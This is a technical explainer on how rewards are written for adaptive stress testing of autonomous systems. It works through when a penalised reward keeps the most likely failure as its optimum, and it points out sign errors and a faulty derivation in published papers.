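# Reward design in adaptive stress testing, and when a reformulated reward keeps the same optimal solution

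## What is adaptive stress testing, and how is its reward written?

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way an autonomous system can fail. An algorithm runs the system in a simulator, often thousands of times. At every step of a run, it picks the random influences on the system, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. Over many runs, it learns which picks cause a failure while staying close to what would plausibly happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, September 2015) introduced the method and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing for airliners. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) used it to steer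 several simulated ships into the path of a vessel with collision avoidance software.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers want to find the most probable run that ends in a failure. They have to express that goal as rewards before an algorithm can work on it, and a carelessly written reward can change which run is optimal.

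### A car approaches a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) built a scene in which a car drives at 25 miles per hour along a neighbourhood road with no other traffic, towards a marked crosswalk where a pedestrian is about to cross. They first presented the study at a 2018 symposium, and several later papers from Stanford reuse the scene.

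The system under test is the controller, vehicle or software whose failures the engineers are looking for. In the crosswalk example, it is driving software based on the Intelligent Driver Model, which keeps to one lane, holds a desired speed and follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Koren and colleagues modified the model to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crosswalk. The software ignores anyone still on the kerb. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsafe, because it may react too late to someone who moves quickly into the road. They wanted to show that the method finds such a weakness, not to build good driving software.

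The software gets its picture of the pedestrian from sensors that make errors, and a filter smooths the readings before they reach it. So there are two ways to bring about a collision: move the pedestrian, or mislead the car. A disturbance is a random influence on the system that the search may choose at each step, and in this scene it consists of six numbers per pedestrian. Two are the components of the pedestrian's acceleration. The other four are errors in the measured velocity and position. With two pedestrians the search chooses twelve numbers per step. (Many papers say "environment action" where this text says disturbance.)

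A disturbance model specifies how probable different disturbances are. Koren and colleagues used a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, so that on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors read correctly. They set its spread parameter to 0.01 for lateral acceleration and to 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and sensor noise. These are modelling choices. Koren and colleagues note that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is or on how attentive the pedestrian is, and they left a more realistic model to future work. In the aircraft study, by contrast, the model of what pilots intend to do came from a large body of radar data covering the whole US airspace.

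The state is the full description of the simulation at one moment. A trajectory is the sequence of states and disturbances from the start of a simulation to its end. The simulation ends when a failure occurs or when it reaches its horizon, a fixed maximum number of steps. Koren and colleagues tried horizons of 50, 75 and 100 steps for one of their algorithms and found that only 100 steps was long enough to cover the scene.

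A failure event is a state in a set E, which the engineers define in advance and the rest of the method takes as given. For ACAS X, E contained the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For the crosswalk, E contained every collision, which was too broad. Koren and colleagues tested three variants of the scene, and in two of them the search returned collisions that were the pedestrian's fault and didn't show a designer what to improve. They suggested restricting E to collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal model of blame in traffic.

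### Why look for a likely failure?

In many domains, a search can almost always find some failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Nobody could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns little from a search that returns it. Aviation engineers also accept that they cannot eliminate the risk of a near mid-air collision, because surveillance is noisy, pilots take time to react, and too many alerts would make a warning system unusable. Once engineers know that failures exist, it is more useful to find out which ones are most likely to occur.

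Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks, following *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Falsification searches for any failure, most-likely failure analysis searches for the most probable failure, and failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails. Adaptive stress testing is a method for most-likely failure analysis. Its objective also differs from that of much of the falsification literature. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out that existing falsification algorithms search for the example with the lowest robustness, a measure of how far a run stays from violating its specification. Adaptive stress testing ignores how bad a failure is. A grazing touch and a full-speed impact are both in E, and the better result is whichever is more probable.

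*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two uses for the most likely failure. Its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure, and it shows designers a way the system can fail, which they can then address. Both uses depend on the search finding the most likely failure, or one nearly as likely.

### The original problem

Write s₀ for the starting state and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the disturbances in order, so that disturbance x₁ takes the simulation from s₀ to s₁, and so on until the last state sₙ. Write p(x | s) for the probability of disturbance x in state s, or its probability density if disturbances are continuous. The original problem is then:

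maximise p(x₁ | s₀) × p(x₂ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E

A solution to this problem is a most likely failure. The probabilities multiply because Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues assume that the disturbances are independent across time. The maximisation is over disturbances alone because, in the standard set-up, they determine the trajectory. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer write each state as a function of the previous state and the chosen disturbance. The number of steps n is not fixed in advance, because a trajectory stops as soon as it fails and only the disturbances up to that point count.

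A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the original problem has a product. Logarithms bridge the difference, since log(ab) = log a + log b. Suppose three disturbances have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.609 and −2.303, which add up to −4.605, and that is the logarithm of 0.01. The sum over a whole trajectory is its path log-likelihood, L:

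L = log p(x₁ | s₀) + log p(x₂ | s₁) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the trajectory with the largest product among those that end in failure also has the largest L. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues attribute this step to the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and the step requires only that it be increasing.

Real path likelihoods are tiny, which is another reason to use logarithms. In one two-aircraft encounter from the 2015 study, the aircraft cross in altitude while one pilot is still reacting to the first instruction from ACAS X, and a near mid-air collision follows 36 seconds into the run. The probability density of that trajectory is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so L is about −39.8. In a three-aircraft encounter, all the aircraft are told to climb at the same rate, and they converge without gaining any vertical separation. The density there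 is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, and L is about −14.4. The study treats such figures as a relative measure of how likely a trajectory is, not as the probability that it will occur.

A probability never exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive, but a density can exceed 1. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 has a density of about 39.9 at its centre, and the logarithm of 39.9 is about +3.7. Lee and colleagues write in their 2015 paper that no term of the reward is positive, and Sitorus and colleagues describe the log-likelihood of a very likely disturbance as close to 0. Both remarks hold for probabilities, but with a narrow density, an ordinary, undisturbed step adds to L instead of subtracting from it.

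The length of a trajectory also matters, because every step contributes a term. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The disturbances were small changes to the pixels of each image, and a failure was a drift of more than 10 metres from the centre of the taxiway. With pixel changes of size 0.028 allowed, the search found a failure that took 26 steps and had a path log-likelihood of −125.8. With changes of size 0.040, it found one that took 11 steps and had a path log-likelihood of −98.1. The disturbances in the shorter failure were less likely on average (about −8.9 per step, against −4.8), but the trajectory as a whole was more likely because it had fewer of them.

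### Four trajectories

A toy version of the crosswalk simulation, with only four possible trajectories, lets us compare rewards by hand. In A, the pedestrian crosses as expected and the car stops 3 metres away from them. In B, a sensor error delays the braking and the car stops half a metre away. C and D end in collisions, C through a moderately unusual combination of disturbances and D through a very unusual one.

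| Trajectory | Ends in failure | Probability | Miss distance | Path log-likelihood L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.8899 | 3 | −0.117 |
| B | no | 0.10 | 0.5 | −2.303 |
| C | yes | 0.01 | – | −4.605 |
| D | yes | 0.0001 | – | −9.210 |

The miss distance measures how close a trajectory without failure came to failing. The four probabilities add up to 1, so these are the only possible trajectories.

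The solution of the original problem is C. Falsification would accept either C or D, and an estimate of the failure probability would be 0.0101, the sum of their probabilities. C is a hundred times as probable as D, so its path log-likelihood is higher by 4.605, the logarithm of 100. A's log-likelihood is higher than C's by about 4.49, so an algorithm that only maximised L would return A, a run in which nothing goes wrong. The most likely run of a system that mostly works is usually one without a failure, so the reward has to include the requirement to end in E.

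### From a constrained problem to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning algorithms work on a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the return is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many such models also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues set γ to 1, so that an improbable disturbance lowers the return by the same amount whether it occurs early or late in the run.

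In adaptive stress testing, the agent is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances, and the car's software is fixed and part of the agent's surroundings. In most applications, the car would be the agent and the pedestrian would be part of its surroundings. The algorithm that chooses the adversary's actions is called the solver. The 2015 study used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of choices and runs most of its simulations on the promising branches. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues added deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy.

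The solver needs only three functions from the simulator, so the method suits software that its owner supplies only as a sealed binary, as with ACAS X. The first function resets the simulation to its starting state. The second advances it by one step under a chosen disturbance and returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred and, if the engineers have defined one, the miss distance. The third checks whether the run is over. The reward function sits between the simulator and the solver and turns those outputs into a single number, and engineers can rewrite it without changing either one.

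The solver chooses disturbances rather than drawing them at random, so it can pick a one-in-a-million sensor error at the first step of the first run. The disturbance model affects the search only through the reward, which penalizes less likely disturbances more heavily.

The reward for a step that does not end the run is log p(x | s). A disturbance with probability 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69, and a one-in-a-million disturbance gives −13.8. These step rewards sum to the path log-likelihood L over the run.

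A run that ends in a failure event receives a constant failure reward R_E, which is zero or positive. R_E is the same for every failure, so it adds the same amount to the returns of C and D and does not change their order. If R_E is 0, the return of a failing trajectory equals its path log-likelihood. The 2015 paper assumes that no reward is added after the run ends, so the solver cannot receive R_E twice.

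The reward enforces the constraint at the end of a run without failure. The cleanest choice is to give such a run a reward of −∞, so that any failure, however improbable, ranks above it and failures are ranked by L alone. In practice, this leaves the solver with nothing to learn from until it finds its first failure, because A and B both receive −∞ even though B nearly ended in a collision. The usual remedy is a finite penalty that adds a constant α, the no-failure penalty, to the miss distance d multiplied by a weight β. B then receives a smaller penalty than A, which encourages the solver to explore near B. A reward may also include a per-step hint h(s), with weight η, to guide the search while the simulation is still running.

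In one notation, the reward is:

- R_E when the run ends in a failure event;
- −α − βd when the run ends without one;
- log p(x | s) − ηh(s) at every other step.

Without hints, a failing trajectory has return L + R_E and any other trajectory has return L − α − βd. Adding the same constant to both ending rewards would shift every return equally and leave the ranking unchanged, so R_E and α affect the ranking only through their sum. That sum is the reward gap, the constant advantage of failing over not failing. The reward preserves the optimum if the trajectories with the highest return are exactly the solutions of the original problem. An infinite α guarantees this whenever a failure with nonzero likelihood exists, but a finite α does so only if the gap is large enough for the problem's trajectories.

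Objectives that depend on whether a run fails are also used outside reinforcement learning. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes one for general-purpose optimisers, in which a trajectory without failure gets its ordinary cost, such as its closeness to a violation, and a failing trajectory gets its negative probability. The Lab adds that a single weighted sum of the two may be easier to optimise in practice, but that sum departs from the original problem.

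### The published versions

Papers write the reward in two families of notation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues use R_E for a failure, −d for an end without failure, where d is the miss distance, and log p(x | s) otherwise. In the common notation, this means α = 0, β = 1 and η = 0. If no miss distance is available, they advise replacing −d with a large negative constant, which amounts to β = 0 and a large α. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues use the same form in another 2018 paper, *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, where they search for encounters in which ACAS X fails and its predecessor does not. Their step reward there is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance times the probability of the state transition that follows, which allows for some remaining randomness in the simulator. Sitorus and colleagues still quote the R_E form as the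 general design in 2026.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer set the reward to 0 for a failure, −α − βf(s) for a run that ends without one, and −g(a) − ηh(s) for any other step. Here f is usually a miss distance, g is a penalty for the disturbance a, and both f and h are optional. This version has more adjustable parameters, but with g = −log p and η = 0 it is the same reward as the other version, with α serving the same purpose as R_E.

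In the published formulas, the penalty is infinite in the 2015 aircraft work and a large finite number in the 2018 crosswalk study. The crosswalk study describes its reward as a modification of the earlier one and notes that the penalty is "not actually −∞". A run without a collision receives −10,000 − 1,000d, where d is the distance between car and pedestrian, so a run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres away receives −13,000. The collisions that the study's two solvers found had returns between −1.7 and −161, so the penalty is far larger in magnitude than any of these returns.

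The 2015 paper defines the reward with a penalty of −∞ for runs that end without failure, but all its ACAS X experiments used a finite penalty. The paper explains that with −∞ the algorithm is largely doing random sampling, because it cannot tell one run without failure from another. The experiments instead used a large negative reward tied to the miss distance, which for aircraft is the distance between them at their closest point. One plot shows the mean reward over 100 encounters on an axis from about −2,200 to −1,400, though at most about 15 of the 100 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. With an infinite penalty, every one of those means would have been −∞. The finite penalty is thus as old as the method, and the crosswalk study's contribution was to publish numerical values for it. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer list the aircraft work as a case with α = ∞ and no heuristics,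 which fits the 2015 definition but not the experiments.

The infinite penalty was still in use after 2018. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) defines the reward with 0, −∞ and log P(a | s), and states that the same trajectory is optimal for both the reward and the original problem. The infinite penalty is a sensible choice for a definition because it makes the equivalence immediate.

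| Version | Failure | End without failure | Ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, aircraft, 2015, as defined | 0 | −∞ | log P of the transition |
| The same study, as run | 0 | large negative number tied to miss distance | log P of the transition |
| Koren and colleagues, crosswalk, 2018 | 0 | −10,000 − 1,000d | −log(1 + M) |
| Lee and colleagues, general method, 2018 | R_E | −d | log p |
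| Koren and colleagues, formulation, 2020 | 0 | −α − βf | −g − ηh |
| Julian and colleagues, taxiing aircraft, 2020 | 0 | −α − βd | log p |
| Koren and colleagues, two simulators, 2021 | 0 | −∞ | log p |

The M in the crosswalk row is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average, in units of the model's spread. It replaces the log-probability, and the two can rank trajectories differently.

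### Wrong signs in the 2020 formulation

The 2020 formulation paper is a natural place to copy the reward from because it is short and general. Some of its signs are printed wrong, so anyone copying the reward should check them.

Without hints, the reward for an ordinary step is −g(a). The paper then recommends a g proportional to log P(a). This makes the step reward −log P(a), which is larger for less likely disturbances. In the toy case, the step rewards would add up to +4.605 for C and +9.210 for D, so the solver would prefer D, the failure that is a hundred times rarer. The same passage describes the reward as proportional to the negative log-likelihood "which promotes likely actions", but such a reward promotes unlikely ones. The step reward should be the log-likelihood, and g should be its negative.

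The penalty also has the wrong sign in the crosswalk example, which gives α = −1 × 10⁵ and β = −1 × 10⁴. With these values, −α − βf is positive, so it rewards runs that end without a collision. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres from the car would earn 100,000 + 30,000 = 130,000, and a collision would earn 0. Trajectory A would have by far the highest reward, and the solver would learn to keep the pedestrian as far from the car as it could. Koren and Kochenderfer had printed the same values beside the same expression a year earlier, in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019).

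The two errors occur in different examples, which makes them harder to spot. The crosswalk example takes g to be the Mahalanobis distance, which grows as disturbances become less likely, so −g has the correct sign and only α and β are wrong. In the paper's cart-pole example, where disturbance forces can topple a pole balanced on a moving cart, α and β are correctly positive (10⁴ and 10³), but g is the log of the probability density, so −g has the wrong sign. The aircraft example has α = ∞, which is fine, but it also sets g to a log-probability, and it reverses that probability by printing the chance of the present state given the next one. All three worked examples therefore contain at least one wrong sign that would make the search fail if implemented as printed.

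There is little doubt about the intended signs, because α is described as a large number that heavily penalises trajectories ending outside the target set, and Koren and Kochenderfer wrote in 2019 that unlikely actions have a higher cost. The 2019 experiments also found collisions, which a solver trained on the reward as printed would have learned to avoid, so the code almost certainly had the right signs. Readers who reimplement the method from the paper could still copy the wrong ones. Julian and colleagues published the same reward in the same year with consistent signs: 0 for a failure, log p(a) for an ordinary step, and −α − βd, with large positive α and β, for a run that ends without a failure.

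## When does the reward have the same best trajectory as the original problem?

A reward with correct signs can still have the wrong best trajectory if its penalty is finite and too small. In a deterministic simulator, where the starting state and the chosen disturbances fix everything that happens, there is an exact condition on the reward gap. (A later section deals with simulators that keep some randomness of their own.)

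### The condition and its proof

Take the reward without per-step hints, and call a run that ends without a failure a safe run. A failing trajectory has return L + R_E, and a safe run has return L − βd − α. The quantity L − βd is the safe run's score. Write S* for the highest score of any safe run, and L* for the path log-likelihood of the most likely failure. Then the reward preserves the optimum exactly when

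R_E + α > S* − L*

The left side is the reward gap. The condition assumes that a most likely failure exists, that its likelihood is not zero, and that some safe run reaches the score S*.

The proof compares the best return among failures with the best return among safe runs. All failures receive the same R_E, so their best return is L* + R_E, and only the most likely failures reach it. The best return among safe runs is S* − α. If the gap exceeds S* − L*, then L* + R_E is larger than S* − α, so only the most likely failures have the highest return. If the gap is equal to S* − L* or smaller, the safe run with score S* has a return at least as high as every failure's, so it is among the trajectories with the highest return and the reward does not preserve the optimum.

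In the toy case with R_E = 0, the gap is α. The table gives the returns of the four trajectories for several values of α and β.

| Trajectory | α = 3, β = 0 | α = 6, β = 0 | α = 10, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 0, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe, 3 m) | −3.12 | −6.12 | −10.12 | −5.12 | −3.12 |
| B (safe, 0.5 m) | −5.30 | −8.30 | −12.30 | −4.80 | −2.80 |
| C (likelier failure) | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
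| D (rarer failure) | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| Highest return | A | C | C | C | B |

Without the miss-distance term (β = 0), the best safe run is A, with a score of −0.117. The threshold is −0.117 + 4.605, or about 4.49, so a penalty of 3 is too small and a penalty of 6 is enough. With β = 1, A's score drops to −3.117, B becomes the best safe run with −2.803, and the threshold falls to about 1.80. A miss distance is never negative, so raising β never raises the score of a safe run. An α that is large enough with β = 0 is therefore large enough with any positive β.

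The last column is the reward that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues published for the general method, with R_E set to 0, which is the usual value according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). The gap is then zero, so only the miss distance separates failures from safe runs. That is not enough in the toy case, where the solver would return the near miss B. The outcome also depends on the units. If the miss distance were in centimetres, A would score about −300 and B about −52, and C would have the highest reward by a wide margin. Measuring aircraft distances in feet gives a similar margin, because two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart.

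### Ties and missing optima

If several failures share the highest path log-likelihood, they also share the highest return, and the solver may report any of them, as in the original problem. A more troublesome tie occurs when the gap exactly equals the threshold, because a safe run and the most likely failure then both have the highest return.

With continuous disturbances, the scores of safe runs can approach S* without reaching it, so there may be no best safe run. In that case, a gap equal to the threshold is also enough. This hardly matters in practice, since nobody knows the threshold precisely enough to set the gap equal to it.

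There may also be no most likely failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues defines a near mid-air collision with strict inequalities, so a vertical separation of exactly 100 feet is not a failure. If a closer approach always requires less likely disturbances, a failure at 99.9 feet is more likely than one at 99 feet, one at 99.99 feet is more likely still, and so on without end. The original problem then has no solution, but the log-likelihoods of these failures approach a limit that can replace L*.

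The reward still works here if the gap exceeds S* − L* by some margin m. Returns then approach L* + R_E, and every safe run's return stays at least m below that value. So any trajectory whose return is within less than m of L* + R_E is a failure, and its likelihood is as close to L* as its return is to L* + R_E. Numbers on a computer have finite precision, so a most likely failure will exist there anyway.

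If the disturbances cannot produce a failure, the original problem has no solution, but a reward with a finite penalty still has a best trajectory, which is the safe run with the highest score. No choice of α prevents this. With an infinite penalty, every trajectory ties with a return of −∞. A solver can therefore return a trajectory in either case, so an engineer has to check that it ends in E.

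Conversely, the original problem can have a solution while the returns have no upper bound. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an example from bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. The example has exactly one solution, but its penalised version is unbounded however large the penalty. It contradicts a theorem that other researchers had published without the necessary assumption of boundedness. In adaptive stress testing, this could happen if a disturbance's density had an infinite peak, or if runs had no maximum length and ordinary steps had densities above 1. It cannot happen if the horizon is finite and the density is bounded.

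### The right winner or the right ranking

In the toy case with α = 6 and β = 0, C correctly ranks first, but the safe run A still ranks above the failure D. For D to outrank A, α has to exceed −0.117 + 9.210, or about 9.09. With β = 1, it has to exceed about 6.41. The claim that the best trajectory is a most likely failure therefore needs a separate threshold from the stronger claim that every failure outranks every safe run.

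The 2020 formulation paper by Koren and colleagues conflates the two conditions. It treats as clear that, heuristics aside, even a highly unlikely failure earns a better reward than a run that finds no failure, and concludes that maximising the reward maximises the probability of a trajectory that ends in failure. The conclusion holds if the gap passes the lower threshold, although the premise can be false for every finite α.

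When disturbances are Gaussian, only an infinite penalty on safe runs would rank every conceivable failure above every safe run. An error of z standard deviations lowers the log density by z²/2 compared with no error, and this reduction grows without limit. An error of 142 standard deviations lowers it by about 10,080, so a collision that depends on such an error can rank below an undisturbed safe run, even with a penalty of 10,000 on the safe run. Engineers lose little by missing a failure that takes 142 standard deviations, and the reward can still have the same best trajectory as the original problem.

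The stronger claim matters more when a search stops early. The tree search of Lee and colleagues keeps the trajectory with the highest return it has seen and reports it at the end. Suppose it runs on the toy case with α = 6 and has tried only A and D when it stops. It reports A, with a return of −6.12, and discards D, the only failure it found. An engineer can avoid this by storing the best failing trajectory separately or by using a larger α. Julian and colleagues give a similar reason for making α and β very large, which is that they want the search to find a failure before it starts to improve the likelihood.

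### Checking the gap after a search

We can't compute the threshold S* − L* before the search because we don't know S* or L*. Once the search has found one failure, we can calculate an upper bound on the threshold. Let l be the path log-likelihood of that failure, and let U be an upper bound on the scores of safe runs. The most likely failure is at least as likely as the one found, so L* is at least l. Then S* − L* is at most U − l, and any gap larger than U − l preserves the optimum.

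For discrete disturbances, U can be set to 0, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and the miss distance only lowers the score. The check is then whether the gap exceeds −l. In the toy case, if the search has found only D, any gap above 9.21 is sufficient. Once the search has found C, that figure drops to 4.61, close to the true threshold of 4.49.

For densities, U is the horizon times the logarithm of the highest density a single step can have, or 0 if that logarithm is negative. This bound can be large. For example, if a reward used log densities for the six disturbances in the crosswalk scene, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other five, a step with no disturbance would have a log density of about 10.6. An undisturbed run of 100 steps would have a total log density of about 1,060.

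A failure ends the run early, so the run collects only part of this sum. A run that collides after 40 steps could collect at most about 424, even if each of its disturbances had the highest possible density. The gap must exceed 636 if the undisturbed run is safe, β is 0 and the most likely failure takes 40 steps. It must be larger still if that failure requires unusual disturbances. A penalty of 500, though more than enough in the toy case, would make the uneventful run optimal here.

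A reward can preserve the optimum even if its gap fails the check. With α = 6 and only D known, for example, the gap is below the 9.21 that the check requires, but the best trajectory is still the same. The engineer can raise α and recompute the returns of the stored trajectories without running the simulator again, since the change lowers the return of every safe run by the same amount. Once the gap passes the check, the reward is known to preserve the optimum, but the solver may still have missed the best trajectory. If the engineer has found only D and sets α to 10, the reward's best trajectory is C, which the solver still has to find.

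### A faulty step in the usual derivation

In their account of the general method, Lee and colleagues state that maximising the reward also maximises the original objective, and they support this with a short derivation. It correctly writes the return as a sum of log-probabilities plus an ending reward, which is R_E for a failure and −d for a safe run:

log p(x₁ | s₀) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁) + ending reward

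The last line of the derivation replaces the sum of logarithms with a product and leaves the ending reward as it was:

p(x₁ | s₀) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁) + ending reward

The paper equates the maximum of the first expression with the maximum of the second, citing the convexity of the logarithm. The version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in December 2020 contains the same equation and justification.

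A more serious fault than the slip about convexity is that the step takes the logarithm of only one of two terms in a sum, which changes that term's weight relative to the other. Taking the logarithm of the entire objective would leave the best trajectory unchanged.

In the following example, the original problem and the reward have different best trajectories. One trajectory fails and has probability 0.001, and another is safe and has probability 0.9. If R_E is 0 and the safe trajectory's miss distance is 5, the failure's ending reward is 5 higher than the safe trajectory's.

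| | Failure | Safe run | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms plus ending reward | −6.91 + 0 = −6.91 | −0.11 − 5 = −5.11 | safe run |
| Product plus ending reward | 0.001 + 0 = 0.001 | 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 | failure |

The solver receives the rewards in the first row, so it would choose the safe run, although anyone relying on the second row would expect it to choose the failure. The product also understates the advantage a failure needs. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with the product an advantage just above 1 would be enough for any problem with discrete disturbances. With logarithms, the required advantage grows as failures become rarer. In this example it is log 0.9 − log 0.001, or about 6.80. For a failure with a path log-likelihood of −39.8, against a safe run whose score is close to 0, it is almost 40.

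The derivation's conclusion still holds if the gap is large enough. A correct version treats failures and safe runs separately. The highest return is either R_E plus the highest L among failures or the highest L − d among safe runs, whichever is larger. When the gap passes the threshold, the first is larger, so the best trajectory is a failure. Among failures, only the sum of logarithms affects the choice, so the failure with the highest return also has the largest product. In the example, an advantage of 7 gives the safe run a return of −7.11, and the failure then comes out ahead in both rows.

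After the derivation, Lee and colleagues add the missing condition that the difference between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large", but they don't say how large. The 2021 paper by Koren and colleagues uses an infinite penalty, so it doesn't need to specify a size.

### Piecewise objectives and weighted sums

The survey by Corso and colleagues gives formulas for the two objectives that general-purpose optimisers can minimise instead, the piecewise objective and the weighted sum. Let c be the ordinary cost of a trajectory, such as its miss distance, and let p be its probability. A trajectory is a failure if c is below a threshold ε. The piecewise objective is c for a safe trajectory and −p for a failure.

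If ε is 0 or higher, this objective has the same best trajectory as the original problem without any tuning. Every safe run has a cost of at least 0, and every failure with nonzero probability has a negative cost, so all failures rank above all safe runs. Among failures, the most likely one has the lowest cost. A negative ε can break this ranking. If failure means that c is below −10, a safe run with a cost of −5 ranks above a failure with a cost of −0.01. Adding a constant to c so that the threshold becomes 0 solves the problem.

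A practical weakness of the piecewise objective is that path probabilities are often so small that all failures have nearly the same objective value. An optimiser that stops when its improvements fall below one in a million would not distinguish between probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸. Log-likelihoods spread these values out, but using them again requires a large enough gap.

The alternative is a weighted sum, c − λp, with a positive weight λ chosen by the user. It can work if c is the same for all failures. In the toy case, c is the miss distance, which is 0 for both collisions, and the sum is lowest for C at any λ below about 3.41. Above that value, A has the lowest sum because its high probability outweighs its miss distance of 3 metres.

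If c also measures how severe a failure is, as robustness does, there may be no λ for which the most likely failure has the lowest sum. Suppose that C is a light touch with c = −0.1 and D is a heavy impact with c = −1. C has a lower sum than D only if λ is above about 91, and a lower sum than A only if λ is below about 3.5, so no weight gives C, the most likely failure, the lowest sum. The sum is lowest for D when λ is below about 4.5 and lowest for A when λ is above that.

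This is a known limitation of weighted sums. C is a reasonable compromise because no other trajectory has both a lower c and a higher probability, which makes C "nondominated". *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that weighted sums find only some nondominated options, called "supported", and may miss others whatever the weights. Replacing p with log p helps in this example because C is then optimal for λ between about 0.20 and 0.26. But an engineer would have to find that narrow range without knowing C in advance.

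Stanford AI Lab calls the piecewise form the ideal, and the survey describes the weighted sum as an objective that "achieves a similar goal". But the two goals can be quite different when the cost is a severity measure.

The survey also defines a cost function for adaptive stress testing: 0 for a failure, λ for an end without failure, and log p for every other step. The log p term has the wrong sign. Since the survey defines the reward as the negative of the cost, the step reward becomes −log p, the same error as in the 2020 formulation. If the step cost is changed to −log p, the total cost is −L for a failure and λ − L for a safe run. The weight λ is then the no-failure penalty α, and the condition on the reward gap applies unchanged.

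### Exact penalties

The threshold for the reward gap is a special case of a general result about replacing a constraint with a penalty, which is an old technique in optimisation. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, considers minimising a function f(x) subject to a constraint on x. The penalised problem drops the constraint and minimises f(x) + λφ(x), where φ(x) is 0 if x satisfies the constraint and positive otherwise. The penalty is exact if the two problems have the same solutions for every λ above some finite value.

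Dolgopolik gives a formula for the smallest such value. Let f* be the best value of f under the constraint. For each x that violates the constraint, the formula takes the ratio (f* − f(x)) / φ(x), where the numerator is how much better f(x) is than f* and the denominator is the size of the violation. The smallest sufficient λ is the least upper bound of these ratios, and the penalty is exact if and only if that bound is finite.

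For adaptive stress testing, let f be −L for a failure and −(L − βd) for a safe run, and let φ be 0 for a failure and 1 for a safe run. The weight λ is then the reward gap. The ratio for a safe run is its score minus L*, and the largest such ratio is S* − L*, the threshold proved above. Dolgopolik also notes that exactly at the threshold, the original solutions still solve the penalised problem, but other solutions may solve it too.

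If a reward relies on the miss distance alone, with R_E = 0 and α = 0, then φ in the formula is the miss distance and λ is β. In the toy case, the ratio is 4.49 / 3, or about 1.50, for A and 2.30 / 0.5, or about 4.61, for B, so β has to exceed 4.61. If B had missed the pedestrian by one centimetre, with the same probability, β would have to exceed 230. The required β grows without limit as a likely miss gets narrower, whereas the constant α applies in full however narrow the miss.

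The shape of the penalty near the boundary matters for the same reason. Dolgopolik shows that a smooth penalty is not exact in general. Suppose a reward penalises a miss at distance d by βd² and has no constant term. In many problems with continuous disturbances, the most likely failure only just reaches E, and a slightly milder disturbance turns it into a near miss. The milder disturbance raises the log-likelihood by roughly kd for some constant k, which exceeds the penalty when d is below k/β. So for any β the best trajectory is a near miss, and increasing β only moves it closer to the boundary. A penalty of βd can avoid this if β is larger than k, and a large enough constant term α avoids it altogether.

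### Failure first, likelihood second

Lee and colleagues describe finding a failure as the reward's primary objective and maximising the likelihood as its secondary one. Such an objective is called lexicographic because, as in dictionary order, the second criterion counts only when two options tie on the first. A common way to solve these problems is to add the objectives, with a much larger weight on the more important one. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the standard choice, in which the weights are powers of a "sufficiently large" constant. In its experiments, a constant of 2 was enough on the test problems that the solver finished in time. As with α in the toy case, the size needed depends on the problem and can be small.

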